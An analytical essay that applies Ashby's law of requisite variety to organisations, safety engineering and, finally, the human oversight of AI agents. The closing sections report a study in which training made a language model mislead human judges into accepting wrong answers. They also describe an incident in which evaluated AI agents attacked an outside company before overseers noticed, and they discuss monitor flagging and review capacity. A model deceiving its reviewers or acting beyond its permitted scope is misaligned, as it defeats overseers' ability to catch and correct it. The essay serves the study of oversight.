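Berrisford also points out that institutions are seldom the only regulator of their target. Parents and teachers both regulate a child, sometimes towards different ends, and Beer ran into the problem that a manager can't control something that other people are also changing. A theorist can count other people's actions as disturbances, much as Ashby did with the mains voltage, and the law still holds. But other people also react. When a tax office closes a loophole, accountants start looking for the next one. In Ashby's game, D moves first and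 the table is fixed, whereas here D sees R's move and can then add rows.

So the theorem still holds, but varieties can be compared numerically only where people have fixed the target, the categories and the period. Traffic lights come close to meeting these conditions. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) proposes a "law of requisite complexity", by which an efficient controller must be at least as complex as whatever it controls. Gershenson and colleagues studied lights that adjust themselves to passing vehicles, and divided the complexity of the lights by the complexity of the traffic. The ratio was above one at almost every density of traffic, and the lights performed furthest from the theoretical best where it fell below one.

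That is the pattern one would hope for, but Gershenson's complexity is a different quantity from Ashby's variety. It is the product of a measure of novelty and a measure of order, so it is high when the two are balanced and lowest when either is extreme. Traffic as random as coin tosses would have hardly any complexity on this measure, but a regulator would need a great deal of variety to cancel its effects. Ashby's proof therefore doesn't cover the law of requisite complexity, which needs its own evidence.

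For most organisations, the law supports only a qualitative diagnosis. One can ask which disturbances need different responses, who has each response, and whether that person will hear of the disturbance in time. The supermarket director doesn't have to know the variety of 400 shops to see that she can't handle 8,000 problems a day, because no sensible way of sorting the problems would close the gap. Ashby's remark about Hitler also holds only loosely. One person can fit responses to only a tiny part of what happens in a country, but "1 man-power" isn't a measure of anything. Writers who cite the law often claim more than this. *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of one of Ashby's later papers, says that many references to the law have only the most tenuous connection with what Ashby wrote, or distort it.

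### Tests on working organisations

Researchers have tried to make the law measurable for about fifty years. Lowe and Tinker (1976), in *The Architecture of Requisite Variety*, ended their account of management control with a list of "observables" and instruments for measuring them. De Raadt (1988), in *Models, information, and systems viability*, argued that the information an organisation needs depends on how uncertain and complex its surroundings are, and on how much success it must have to stay viable. De Raadt expressed this relationship quantitatively, derived several hypotheses from it and tested them on data from insurance agents. Insurance agents were a sensible choice because their sales would give a fairly plain measure of success.

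Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *Requisite Variety and Firm Performance*, objected that earlier tests had measured variety without considering whether it was the variety a firm needed. A firm may employ people from twenty professions and still have nobody who can deal with its current problem. They studied 174 software firms that had gone public, and tested whether requisite variety helped the firms to notice risks, innovate and perform well. Neither their abstract nor de Raadt's reports the results. The two studies show that researchers can turn the law into hypotheses about real businesses, but this doesn't show that the hypotheses are true.

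Schwaninger and Scheef tested Beer's model by surveying organisations and scoring each of the five functions on a five-point scale. They predicted that organisations with stronger functions would be more viable, and the data supported their hypotheses. They also cite two earlier dissertations. One, on start-up companies, gave mixed results but found that System 4, the outward-looking function, had a significant positive influence on viability. The other found a strong correlation between Beer's functions and the long-term survival of professional networks inside Siemens.

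This is evidence that well-managed organisations last, but it bears only indirectly on Ashby's law, because the study scored functions such as planning out of five and didn't count responses or disturbances. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a company that is doing well can afford a planning department. Beer distinguished System 3 from its auditing channel, but Schwaninger and Scheef found no statistical difference between the answers about each, so they merged the two. Beer also claimed that his functions are necessary and sufficient for survival. A correlation can't establish that, and the claim goes well beyond Ashby's theorem, which gives only a necessary condition. Schwaninger and Scheef know of no published case in which an application of the model failed. They count this in its favour, but they also remark that many of the case reports came from people who wanted to convince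 others of the model's usefulness, and such people have little reason to write up a failure.

### Variety at the right scale

More local variety will not solve the problem of the 400 bags of salad. Suppose each shop manager learns of the danger separately and decides alone whether to clear the shelves. If each judges correctly 99 times out of 100, the chance that all 400 get it right is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. The managers have 400 bits of variety between them, but the chain needs only one bit, withdraw or don't withdraw, as long as every shop acts on it together.

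Bar-Yam (2004), in *Multiscale variety in complex systems*, identified this gap in Ashby's law, which counts a system's responses without considering how its parts must combine to produce them. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, have since worked out a multi-scale version. They divide a system into components x₁, x₂ and so on, and pair each component xᵢ with yᵢ, the conditions that call for distinct responses from it. The system matches its environment if

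H(yᵢ|xᵢ) = 0 for every i,

which means that anyone who knows what a component is doing can tell which condition it is responding to. This is stricter than matching the environment overall, because each part must have the variety that its own position demands.

Their simplest example is a pair of rooms, each with its own thermostat. Suppose each thermostat is on half the time, so each has 1 bit of information. The information in the pair can lie at two scales. Scale 1 covers every detail of what the pair does, and scale 2 covers only what the two thermostats do jointly.

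| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Thermostats that switch independently** | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| **Thermostats that always switch together** | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Both rows add up to 2 bits, an example of what Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call the sum rule. Parts with a given amount of variety can use it to act separately or together, so increasing variety at one scale reduces it at the other.

The multi-scale law requires a system to have at least as much information as its environment at every scale. If the two rooms get cold independently, the environment has 2 bits at scale 1, and thermostats that always switch together have only 1. If the rooms always get cold together, the environment has 1 bit at each scale, and independent thermostats have no information at scale 2. Independent thermostats would still satisfy Ashby's original law, with 2 bits against the environment's 1, even though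 they would often heat one cold room and leave the other. Like the original, the new law gives only a necessary condition for control, since thermostats that heated each room exactly when it was hot would also satisfy it.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam apply the same reasoning to government. A ministry that sets one education policy for a whole country will fail if every town has different needs. Towns that each set their own policy on international trade, or each try to regulate a company that operates in all of them, will fail because these tasks require them to act together. The formalism doesn't specify how the parts come to do so. Two unconnected thermostats will switch together if their rooms happen to cool at the same time. Similarly, the shop managers don't need a director to coordinate them if they all read the same public warning and act on it.

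An organisation could also send every decision to the top, but its control is then limited by how many decisions the person there can make. Suppose ten fire crews each guard a village on the same river. On the night of a flood, every village needs either pumps or sandbags, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of need, or 10 bits. The crews may act only on orders from the county's chief officer, who has time to make three of these choices before the water arrives. She can produce only 2³ = 8 different deployments, even if she commands a hundred crews. By Ashby's law, at least 1,024/8 = 128 outcomes remain. She achieves this minimum by choosing for three villages and sending pumps to the other seven. If all the patterns are equally likely, every village gets what it needs in only one flood out of 128 on average.

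In general, if the crews' actions follow entirely from the officer's orders, then

H(actions) ≤ H(orders).

If each crew instead looks at its own village and decides what to bring, the ten crews supply all 10 bits and every village gets the right equipment. But suppose a dam upstream begins to crack and it takes all ten crews to hold it. A crew looking at its own village can't know this, so a single order from the officer is more useful than the ten local judgements.

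She could also appoint two deputies who can each make three choices of their own. Together the three of them can choose for nine villages, and the floor falls from 128 outcomes to two. If the deputies refer every choice back to her for approval, the floor stays at 128. Ashby's "one man-power" would fairly describe a dictator whose officials all needed his signature for every choice, but real dictators leave many choices to other people.

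## How does resilience engineering use the law?

Safety researchers use the law mainly in an argument about written procedures. A procedure can cover only situations that have already happened and those its writers imagined, and real work produces others. If the work still goes well on most days, someone must be supplying responses that aren't in the manual, and usually that can only be the people doing the job.

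Hollnagel's *Staying in Nested Loops* (2024) puts this argument to air traffic controllers and pilots. In his everyday version of the law, a regulator loses control when something happens that it can't recognise or can't respond to. He compares modern air transport with the governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines in 1788, a mechanical device that adjusted the flow of steam. The governor needed few responses because a steam engine is predictable. Hollnagel argues that people who design air traffic systems or train the staff need "requisite imagination", Adamski and Westrum's term for the ability to imagine key aspects of the future one is planning for. He distinguishes the work that planners picture (work-as-imagined) from the work that people end up doing (work-as-done).

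When people try to foresee what can go wrong, they are most likely to miss combinations of problems. Suppose a control tower has a manual with one page for each of 20 problems, such as fog, a radio failure or a dog on the runway. Covering every pair would take another 190 pages, and every group of three another 1,140. Covering every possible combination would take more than a million pages.

But counting pages exaggerates the problem, because "hold all departures" is a sensible response to thousands of these combinations, just as sherry suited two of the butler's three possible guests. Hollnagel describes the set of possible events as potentially unlimited, but even an unlimited set may require only a few responses. For example, "leave by the nearest exit" is the right response to nearly every office fire. The argument therefore also needs the premise that situations will arise in which every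 response in the manual is wrong.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that in unusual conditions people may be safer departing from the rules than following them. They cite a history of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that caught fire in 1988. The emergency plan was for the crew to gather in the accommodation block and wait for helicopters, but smoke kept the helicopters away, and many who waited died there. The 61 survivors got down to the sea, some by rope and some by jumping.

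### Small adjustments

Most departures from procedure are far less dramatic. Hollnagel (2023), in *Human factors in control*, gives the example of a radar controller at Langen, near Frankfurt, giving an arriving flight its route. The standard wording takes 4.7 seconds. The controller leaves out "identified", "cleared" and "approved", adds "Gude", the local hello, and finishes in 3.0 seconds. Each arrival needs about 14 transmissions, so 50 arrivals an hour need 700. On one frequency, not counting pilots' readbacks, these would fill 55 minutes of every hour at 4.7 seconds each, but 35 minutes at 3 seconds each.

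The controller's shorter wording relieves a nearly full channel, but it also removes words that help a pilot who has misheard the rest. Hollnagel quotes a forecast that clear, unambiguous phrases will substantially reduce runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Safety-II therefore treats variation in human performance as a resource as well as a source of error. In Hollnagel's account, people rarely have all the time, staff and information that a job assumes, so they adjust what they do to fit the conditions. Because they lack time and information, their adjustments are approximate, and these approximate adjustments are why work usually succeeds and why it sometimes fails.

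Sometimes people have to make the same adjustment every day because of a gap in the design. Hollnagel and Dekker describe a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods of operating theatres with new equipment for monitoring patients on a heart-lung machine. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff had to rearrange the display before each operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and displayed that window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it each time.

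### Weick's complicated people

Karl Weick, an American organisational psychologist, connected safety with requisite variety long before resilience engineering was named. In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability*, Weick (1987) argued that the people who run complex technology are often less varied than the technology, and that organisations must increase human complexity to match. Drawing on air traffic control and NASA, he recommended better communication and more delegation. He looked to teams because people with different training notice different things. However, team members have to tell each other what they notice. In Ashby's example, a farmer and his wife can together distinguish sixteen kinds of chick, but neither can identify a chick's kind without asking the other.

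Weick also valued stories. A nurse who has heard how a colleague mistook a loose sensor lead for a stopped heart has a response ready for a situation she has never faced.

He later studied high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which run dangerous technology and are supposed to have few accidents. According to The Field Guide's summary of a 1999 paper by Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, one of the five habits they found there was a reluctance to simplify. Staff cultivated requisite variety by considering several interpretations of a problem at once.

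In the 2003 interview *Sense and Reliability*, Weick challenged executives to complicate themselves. His example, reproduced on the web page *Quotes*, is the Naskapi hunters of Labrador. To decide where to look for caribou, a hunter held a caribou's shoulder blade over a fire until it cracked, and somebody read the cracks. This made the choice more or less random, so the caribou couldn't learn where the hunters would be, and the hunters didn't overhunt any area.

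The hunting story illustrates a different principle from Ashby's law. In the entropy version of the law, random responses count against a regulator because they don't depend on the disturbance. A hunter who obeyed the bone would ignore fresh tracks. Randomness helps him only because caribou learn hunters' habits. A power station operator who chose her responses at random would gain nothing, because a leaking pipe doesn't adapt to what she does.

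### Mapping a bad night

*Resilience in Everyday Operations* (Rankin, Lundberg and colleagues, 2014) presents a framework for analysing such adaptations. It draws on nine focus groups with people who handle safety issues in health care, nuclear power, transport and the emergency services. The researchers sought examples of everyday situations near the margins of safety and of how people had actually behaved in them, which often differs from textbook assumptions. The framework they built from these examples covers the context of an adaptation, what made it possible, and how it affected the rest of the system. They also developed the variety space diagram, which illustrates how the system's variability, the disturbances, and the constraints on the work affect performance.

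A hypothetical night on a hospital ward shows how variability, disturbances and constraints can interact. The ward has 24 beds and 20 patients. The staff can absorb the ordinary variability in admissions, from none to four a night, because four beds are free. The disturbance is a coach crash that brings nine patients. The constraints are the number of beds, a rule that every patient must have one, and an emergency department too full to keep anyone. The ward manager follows her written instructions and phones other wards for beds, but they have none.

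She has now run out of official responses, and five patients have nowhere to go. She notices that five others are due to go home in the morning. She moves them to armchairs in the day room, breaking the rule about beds, and borrows a nurse from the ward next door to look after them. All nine new patients now have beds, but the next ward is a nurse short and could cope with less if something went wrong. If the hospital adds the day room to its plan the following week, every ward manager will be able to use the response she improvised.

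An analyst who looked only at the first ward would count this as a success and miss the risk next door, so it makes sense to record effects on the whole system. But focus groups can't show how often such improvisations work. People remember the night when using the day room worked more readily than the night when a patient fell out of an armchair, and they may be less willing to discuss the fall in front of colleagues.

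### Who can see and who can act

The ward manager could help nine patients only because another ward had a nurse to spare. Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, generalises this in the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021). He says that no unit can have enough capacity by itself to stretch beyond its usual limits, because resources are finite and the world keeps changing. An emergency department, for example, can adapt to a mass-casualty event only up to a point. Neighbouring units must recognise when it is running out of responses and be ready to help before it has none left.

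Woods's example is the early months of COVID-19. Existing guidelines called for treating low blood oxygen aggressively, and doctors had to learn that this could be excessive. They quickly formed an informal network to compare what they were seeing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was also adapting, but it sent hospitals new guidance several times a day, faster than they could absorb it.

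The engineering psychologist John Flach (2012), writing in *Complexity*, argues from Ashby's law that classical hierarchies are an inadequate basis for dealing with unanticipated variability. He says the same of servomechanisms, devices that correct departures from a set target, as a thermostat does. He suggests looking at alternatives such as self-organising systems, in which order arises from the parts without anyone directing the whole. Flach and colleagues (2016) defend "muddling through" as an intelligent response to complexity and say managers should support it rather than try to correct it.

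Ashby's law doesn't rule out hierarchies. The county's chief officer could make only three choices before the flood, so she needed crews who could choose for themselves. But those crews couldn't see the cracking dam. *Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes communication, which determines what each part of an organisation can observe, from decisions, which determine what it can control. Spreading authority helps with control, but people who act separately still need some way to learn about a shared danger.

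Hollnagel describes an organisation as a set of nested feedback loops. The pilot or controller, at what safety researchers call the sharp end, watches the work itself. A supervisor hears about events, managers read reports and trends, and a government regulator sees deviations from its standards. Feedback takes hours or days near the bottom and months or years near the top. At each level, someone has already filtered and interpreted the information, usually in ways that the people above don't know about. Hollnagel says that the regulator faces "a nearly impossible challenge".

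A ministry cannot respond to each disturbance in an aircraft's cockpit. But even if it acts slowly, it can help by changing the responses available to others, as the supermarket director did when she let shops spend £500 on repairs. Hollnagel observes that organisations more often learn what to avoid. After an accident they forbid whatever somebody did, and unless they also provide an alternative, front-line staff have one fewer response.

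### People and machines as one regulator

In many workplaces, machines already supply some of the responses. Since 1983 Hollnagel and Woods have argued that researchers should study a person and a machine together, an idea they developed in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005). On this view, the pilots and automatic equipment in a cockpit form one controlling system. Hollnagel defines the system's boundary by function, so it includes anything that matters for keeping control and that the system can effectively control.

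This changes how an engineer should count responses. Hollnagel wants the functions of people and machines to overlap, so that either can take over some of the other's work when conditions change. A traditional designer instead divides the work according to what each does better. Hollnagel thinks people are good at anticipating, like Ashby's mouse that runs when it sees the cat, and machines are good at compensating, like a thermostat.

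A person and a machine can also work against each other. When Boeing introduced the 737 MAX, it wanted pilots of earlier 737s to fly it without further training, so the aircraft contained software meant to compensate for its differences from the older models. Hollnagel and Dekker recount that neither the pilots nor the airlines knew the software existed, and that it forced the nose down in two fatal accidents. Adding the pilots' responses to the software's would overstate their combined ability to control the aircraft, because the software was itself a disturbance for the pilots.

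### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who try to remove people from a plant still leave them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In Ashby's terms, the machine handles the disturbances for which somebody has already worked out a response, and a person has to handle the rest.

Suppose five operators run a chemical plant by hand and deal with 1,000 disturbances a year, or 200 each. An automatic system then takes over 990 of them, leaving ten, or two per operator. If those ten are all different kinds, an operator will meet any particular kind about once in five years. The kinds left to the operators are probably also the hardest.

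The operators will also be out of practice. Bainbridge reports that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. He has to take over when something is wrong with the plant and he needs more skill than usual. He may also know too little about the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator answering an alarm may not have time for that.

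The operator can't simply watch more carefully, either. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't stay focused for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was there.

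Automation can also hide a fault. Suppose the lid of the laboratory's water bath warps and lets out a little more heat each day. The thermostat keeps the heater on a little longer, and the water stays at 37 °C. A technician who checks only the temperature will notice nothing until the heater is on all the time and the water begins to cool. She could catch the fault earlier by watching how long the heater runs, because a good regulator keeps disturbances from showing in the temperature. Bainbridge similarly recommends that automatic systems also monitor the variables they control for unusual movements.

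She also suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation. If a plant can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. She concluded that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

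Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary on her paper, applies it to offices where AI agents do the work and a person monitors them. The supermarket chain could face the same problem. The manager who cancelled the lilies knew about the funeral, so she supplied a response that the AI system lacked. She would also need to know roughly how many lilies her shop sells in a normal week. Her successor, who has never ordered flowers by hand, might not know this and might accept the second and third crates.

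The 2020 blog post *There is no escape from Ashby's Law* gives a more hopeful account from software engineering. Programs that run computer infrastructure sometimes get into states that their designers never imagined. The on-call engineers then work out what happened and fix it, because people can revise their picture of a system in ways that the control software can't. The post describes programs with fixed designs, but AI systems that can diagnose a fault and rewrite code now do some of the engineers' work. The engineers will still have Bainbridge's problem if they are called only for faults that the AI can't fix.

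### Freedom and standard methods

People's adjustments can supply missing responses, but allowing more of them doesn't always help, because one person's adjustment can be a disturbance for someone else. Suppose a nurse starts her shift by taking over six patients from six colleagues. If each colleague writes notes in one of four ways, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible patterns, or 12 bits of variety that have nothing to do with the patients. A standard form removes all 12 bits, so the nurse can give her attention to the differences between the patients.

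Flach accepts this objection. In his blog post *Requisite Variety*, he warns that excess variety within an organisation can act as noise. He replies that an organisation has to match its variety to the problem and coordinate it. A golfer can move in far more ways than any one shot requires. To putt well, he locks most of his joints and keeps only the few movements he needs, and for a long drive he frees others. Similarly, Flach wants organisations to set up lines of authority, procedures and displays that suit each kind of work, and to change them when the work changes.

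Hollnagel and Dekker are warier of restrictions. They want to keep the variability of work within acceptable limits, but not "by using constraints and compliance" to make people fit the job. They propose that managers first ask workers what gets in their way and which of the organisation's demands is the stupidest. This is a good way to find rules that remove useful responses, but it gives a manager no method for keeping six nurses from writing notes in four different ways. Constraints can also help, as they do for Flach's golfer, who succeeds because he constrains himself.

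The law supports Flach's view on this point. A standard is useful where people depend on each other's actions and their methods vary in ways that don't reflect differences in the situation. People need discretion where situations differ and they can tell on the spot which one they face. The controller at Langen needs discretion because the runway may be wet or dry, and a standard because a pilot must understand "cleared" the same way on every flight.

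### How good is the evidence?

There is little evidence that giving people more possible responses leads to fewer accidents. Ashby's theorem can't show that people with more freedom will choose well. High-reliability organisations delegate decisions to those closest to the danger, but they also train constantly, study near misses and recruit people who care about safety, so it is hard to tell how much delegation contributes. *High reliability organizations* (2019) raises the question of whether such arrangements consistently reduce accidents or whether the ideal is largely an illusion.

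A clean record is weak evidence that a plant's safety methods work. If a plant averages one serious accident every 20 years over the long run, and accidents occur independently, it has a 37 per cent chance of having none in any given 20 years. Researchers who select plants with clean records will therefore include some that were lucky, and may attribute that luck to the plants' methods.

In health care, researchers have also described many occasions when clinicians adapted and prevented harm, but they have mostly inferred the link between adaptability and better care without measuring it. Piper Alpha has a similar weakness as evidence. It shows that breaking a rule can save lives, but jumping into the North Sea would be a very bad choice on most platforms and in most fires. Successful departures from the rules may also never be investigated, while investigators tend to record the failed ones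 as violations.

Comparing accident rates wouldn't solve this. Suppose a hospital finds that patients are harmed in 1 per cent of cases where staff departed from procedure and 0.1 per cent of cases where they followed it. The departures may have caused the difference, or staff may have departed from procedure mainly on nights that were already going wrong. A fairer test would let a randomly chosen half of the ward managers borrow nurses and open day rooms without asking permission, and then compare all the wards, including those that lent nurses. Disasters are too rare to compare in such a trial, so researchers would have to measure something more common, such as falls or hours spent waiting for a bed.

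## Can human overseers keep up with fast, varied AI systems?

Bainbridge's plant operators had to deal with a few hard faults a year. People who oversee AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out long tasks on their own, may face thousands of choices a minute. Each wrong choice is a disturbance that somebody has to respond to before it pushes an essential variable outside its limits.

Whether overseers can keep up depends on how many situations the AI systems create that need different responses, how fast these situations arrive, and which responses the overseers will actually use. Mistakes that call for the same response count as one. If a supermarket chain's AI system orders too many lilies for one shop and too many roses for another, the manager overseeing it can treat both as the same kind of mistake. But if the system orders cheese from a supplier whose cheese has made people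 ill, she needs a different response and has less time to find it.

### Responses people have and responses they use

Overseers can usually do less than a list of their powers suggests. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguish intrinsic variety, which is everything a system could do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in operation. Their example is a heating system that could keep a house warm in any weather but lets it get cold in a blizzard because someone has set it never to run at full power.

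They also describe temporal variety, the ability to sense and act often enough. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless, no matter how powerful its heater is. A security guard who sees a door once every three minutes may give an intruder two and a half minutes to force it.

Ashby's mathematics could already express both ideas, through the entropy version of the law and targets with a time limit. But the names are useful because job descriptions and laws tend to list intrinsic variety. Chin and colleagues go too far when they require a system's effective variety to meet the variety of its environment, as the earlier counterexample of the butler with two useful bottles shows.

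Suppose a bank employee checks the loans that an AI system recommends, and can approve, amend or reject each one. If she used the three responses equally often, each decision would carry 1.58 bits. If she instead approves 99 out of 100 loans and rejects the other, each decision carries only 0.08 bits on average. This doesn't prove that she is failing. She is a perfect regulator if exactly one recommendation in 100 is bad and she rejects that one, but she contributes nothing if she picks the one to reject at random. Her approval rate is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart her manager would have to add some loans that he knows to be bad and count how many she stops.

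### How many people would it take?

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The number comes from figures Anthropic published in September, as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

Suppose that each agent makes one choice a minute among eight equally likely options, which is 3 bits. Together the agents then produce

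30,000 × 3 / 60 = 1,500 bits a second.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have estimated that a person's throughput in tasks such as typing is about 10 bits a second. At that rate, 150 people could just about register every choice as it happened. A week has 168 hours, or 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours, so round-the-clock cover would take about 630 staff, not allowing for leave.

The assumed rate of one choice a minute is reasonable. Mint also reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions during August. If the 30,000 agents made all of them, each averaged about 0.75 decisions a minute.

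In some ways the estimate is far too high. Agents rarely choose among eight equally likely options. If an observer could predict an agent's choice 90% of the time, and the other seven options shared the remaining 10% probability equally, each choice would carry 0.75 bits, and 38 people would be enough instead of 150. Agents that run on the same model will probably also repeat each other's mistakes, and a person who has understood a mistake once can recognise it elsewhere. Most importantly, nobody needs to check most choices, such as which of two files an agent opened first, because they don't matter.

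In another way, the estimate is far too low, because registering a choice is much easier than judging it. A clerk can type "option 5" in about a second without knowing whether it will delete the customer records. To find out, she may have to read the agent's instructions, part of the program and its test results, which contain vastly more than 3 bits.

It is more useful to ask what share of the choices matter and how long a person needs to judge one. At one choice a minute, 30,000 agents make 43.2 million choices a day. If reviewers work five eight-hour shifts a week, the company would need roughly this many of them:

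| Share of choices that matter | 1 minute each | 10 minutes each | 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 1,000** | 126 | 1,260 | 7,560 |
| **1 in 100,000** | 1 | 13 | 76 |

The number of reviewers needed ranges from one to more than 7,000, so a claim that people can or can't keep up is of little use without evidence about these two quantities. The figures in the table apply only if someone has already picked out the choices that matter. If reviewers had to search all 43.2 million choices to find the 432 important ones, they would save no work.

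Anthropic relies mostly on software to choose which transcripts people review. The software flags one or two in every thousand, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Mint reports that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that about 50 cases reach people. People therefore see about one in every one to two million transcripts by this route. A single reviewer working a 40-hour week could spend 48 minutes on each of the 50 cases, which may well be enough. Her success depends mainly on whether the software sends her the right cases.

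### Code review at one company

The best field evidence comes from software companies, which keep records of every change and every review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company with several hundred people in research and development. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set them the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main version.

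The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Since developers started using AI tools in different months, they could compare each developer's output before and after starting. They accounted for company-wide trends by looking at colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months.

In early 2025 the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, and AI tools had written about nine-tenths of all pull requests. The researchers attribute only part of this rise to AI, and their main estimate is that it increased the number of pull requests 1.46 times. They are more confident that AI caused an increase than they are of its size, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

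The reviewers had to cope with the whole increase, whatever its cause. There were also more developers by then, so the company's total output of pull requests grew 3.1 times. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, and each reviewer's load roughly doubled. These are the shares of pull requests that received each kind of review:

| | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Any human review** | 89% | 68% |
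| **Human review with a written comment** | 39% | 21% |
| **Human approval without comment** | about 50% | about 50% |
| **Automated AI review** | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This pattern would be expected if human review were a channel already running near its capacity. For every 100 pull requests the company produced at the start, it was producing about 310 in the same length of time by the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

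The reviewers still had all their intrinsic variety, since any of them could reject a change, ask for another test or question the design. But they used those responses on a smaller share of the changes, so their effective variety fell relative to the work.

The decline in human review may not have done any harm. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Perhaps the reviewers stopped reading only changes that had never needed review. But somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, and people were now reading a smaller share of the code. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

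They also found that AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to merging, after allowing for size, and drew about 9 per cent more human comments. So when people did review the AI's work, it took more of their time, although the AI-written changes may also have been harder in ways the records don't show. Late in the study, the company began letting software approve some changes by itself.

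This was one company with no limit on its spending on AI tools, and its output probably grew more than most firms' would. But companies that develop AI are under similar pressure. Kwa (2026) notes that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there. At OpenAI, researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once.

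An experimenter who already has the right answers can count the errors that reviewers miss. Company records can't show this number, because nobody knows how many errors there were. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a language model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a correct short program. The researchers then trained the model further on ratings of its answers, a standard method. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers about the text 24 percentage points more often than before the training, and wrong programs 18 points more often.

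Those models were much weaker than today's, and the experimenters imposed the time limits, but reviewers whose workload has doubled are also short of time. In terms of Ashby's law, the training had made good and bad answers harder to tell apart, so less information about the errors reached the people who were supposed to stop them.

### Nine days in July

An overseer can have the right response and still use it too late. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not discover that its agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents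 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

At 30 seconds each, a person would need 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read 70,000 messages. But OpenAI didn't need a different response to each message. Stopping all the agents is one response, and ordering it takes only one bit. The company didn't have the information it needed to make that decision until nine days after the attack began, a week after it ended. Giving its staff more powers wouldn't have helped unless they had also found out sooner.

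Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering the July attack. The pause could prevent another attack, but it came too late to stop that one. We can't tell from one incident how often overseers are this slow, since the cases they catch early are less likely to become news.

### What European law requires of overseers

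The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Under Article 14, the company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

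This is a sensible list by Ashby's standards, because it covers both the information and the responses an overseer needs. But Article 14 sets no maximum number of decisions per overseer and no minimum time for each. It requires only that oversight be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A recruiter might have one eight-hour day to check how an AI system has ranked 1,000 applicants. Even if she understands the system and may overrule it at any time, she has only about 29 seconds per applicant. A court would have to decide whether anybody can oversee the system "effectively" at that speed.

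It may be difficult even to prove that a human overseer could have intervened. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, points out that an ordinary log shows that a system acted and when, but not whether a person had the authority and enough time to stop the action.

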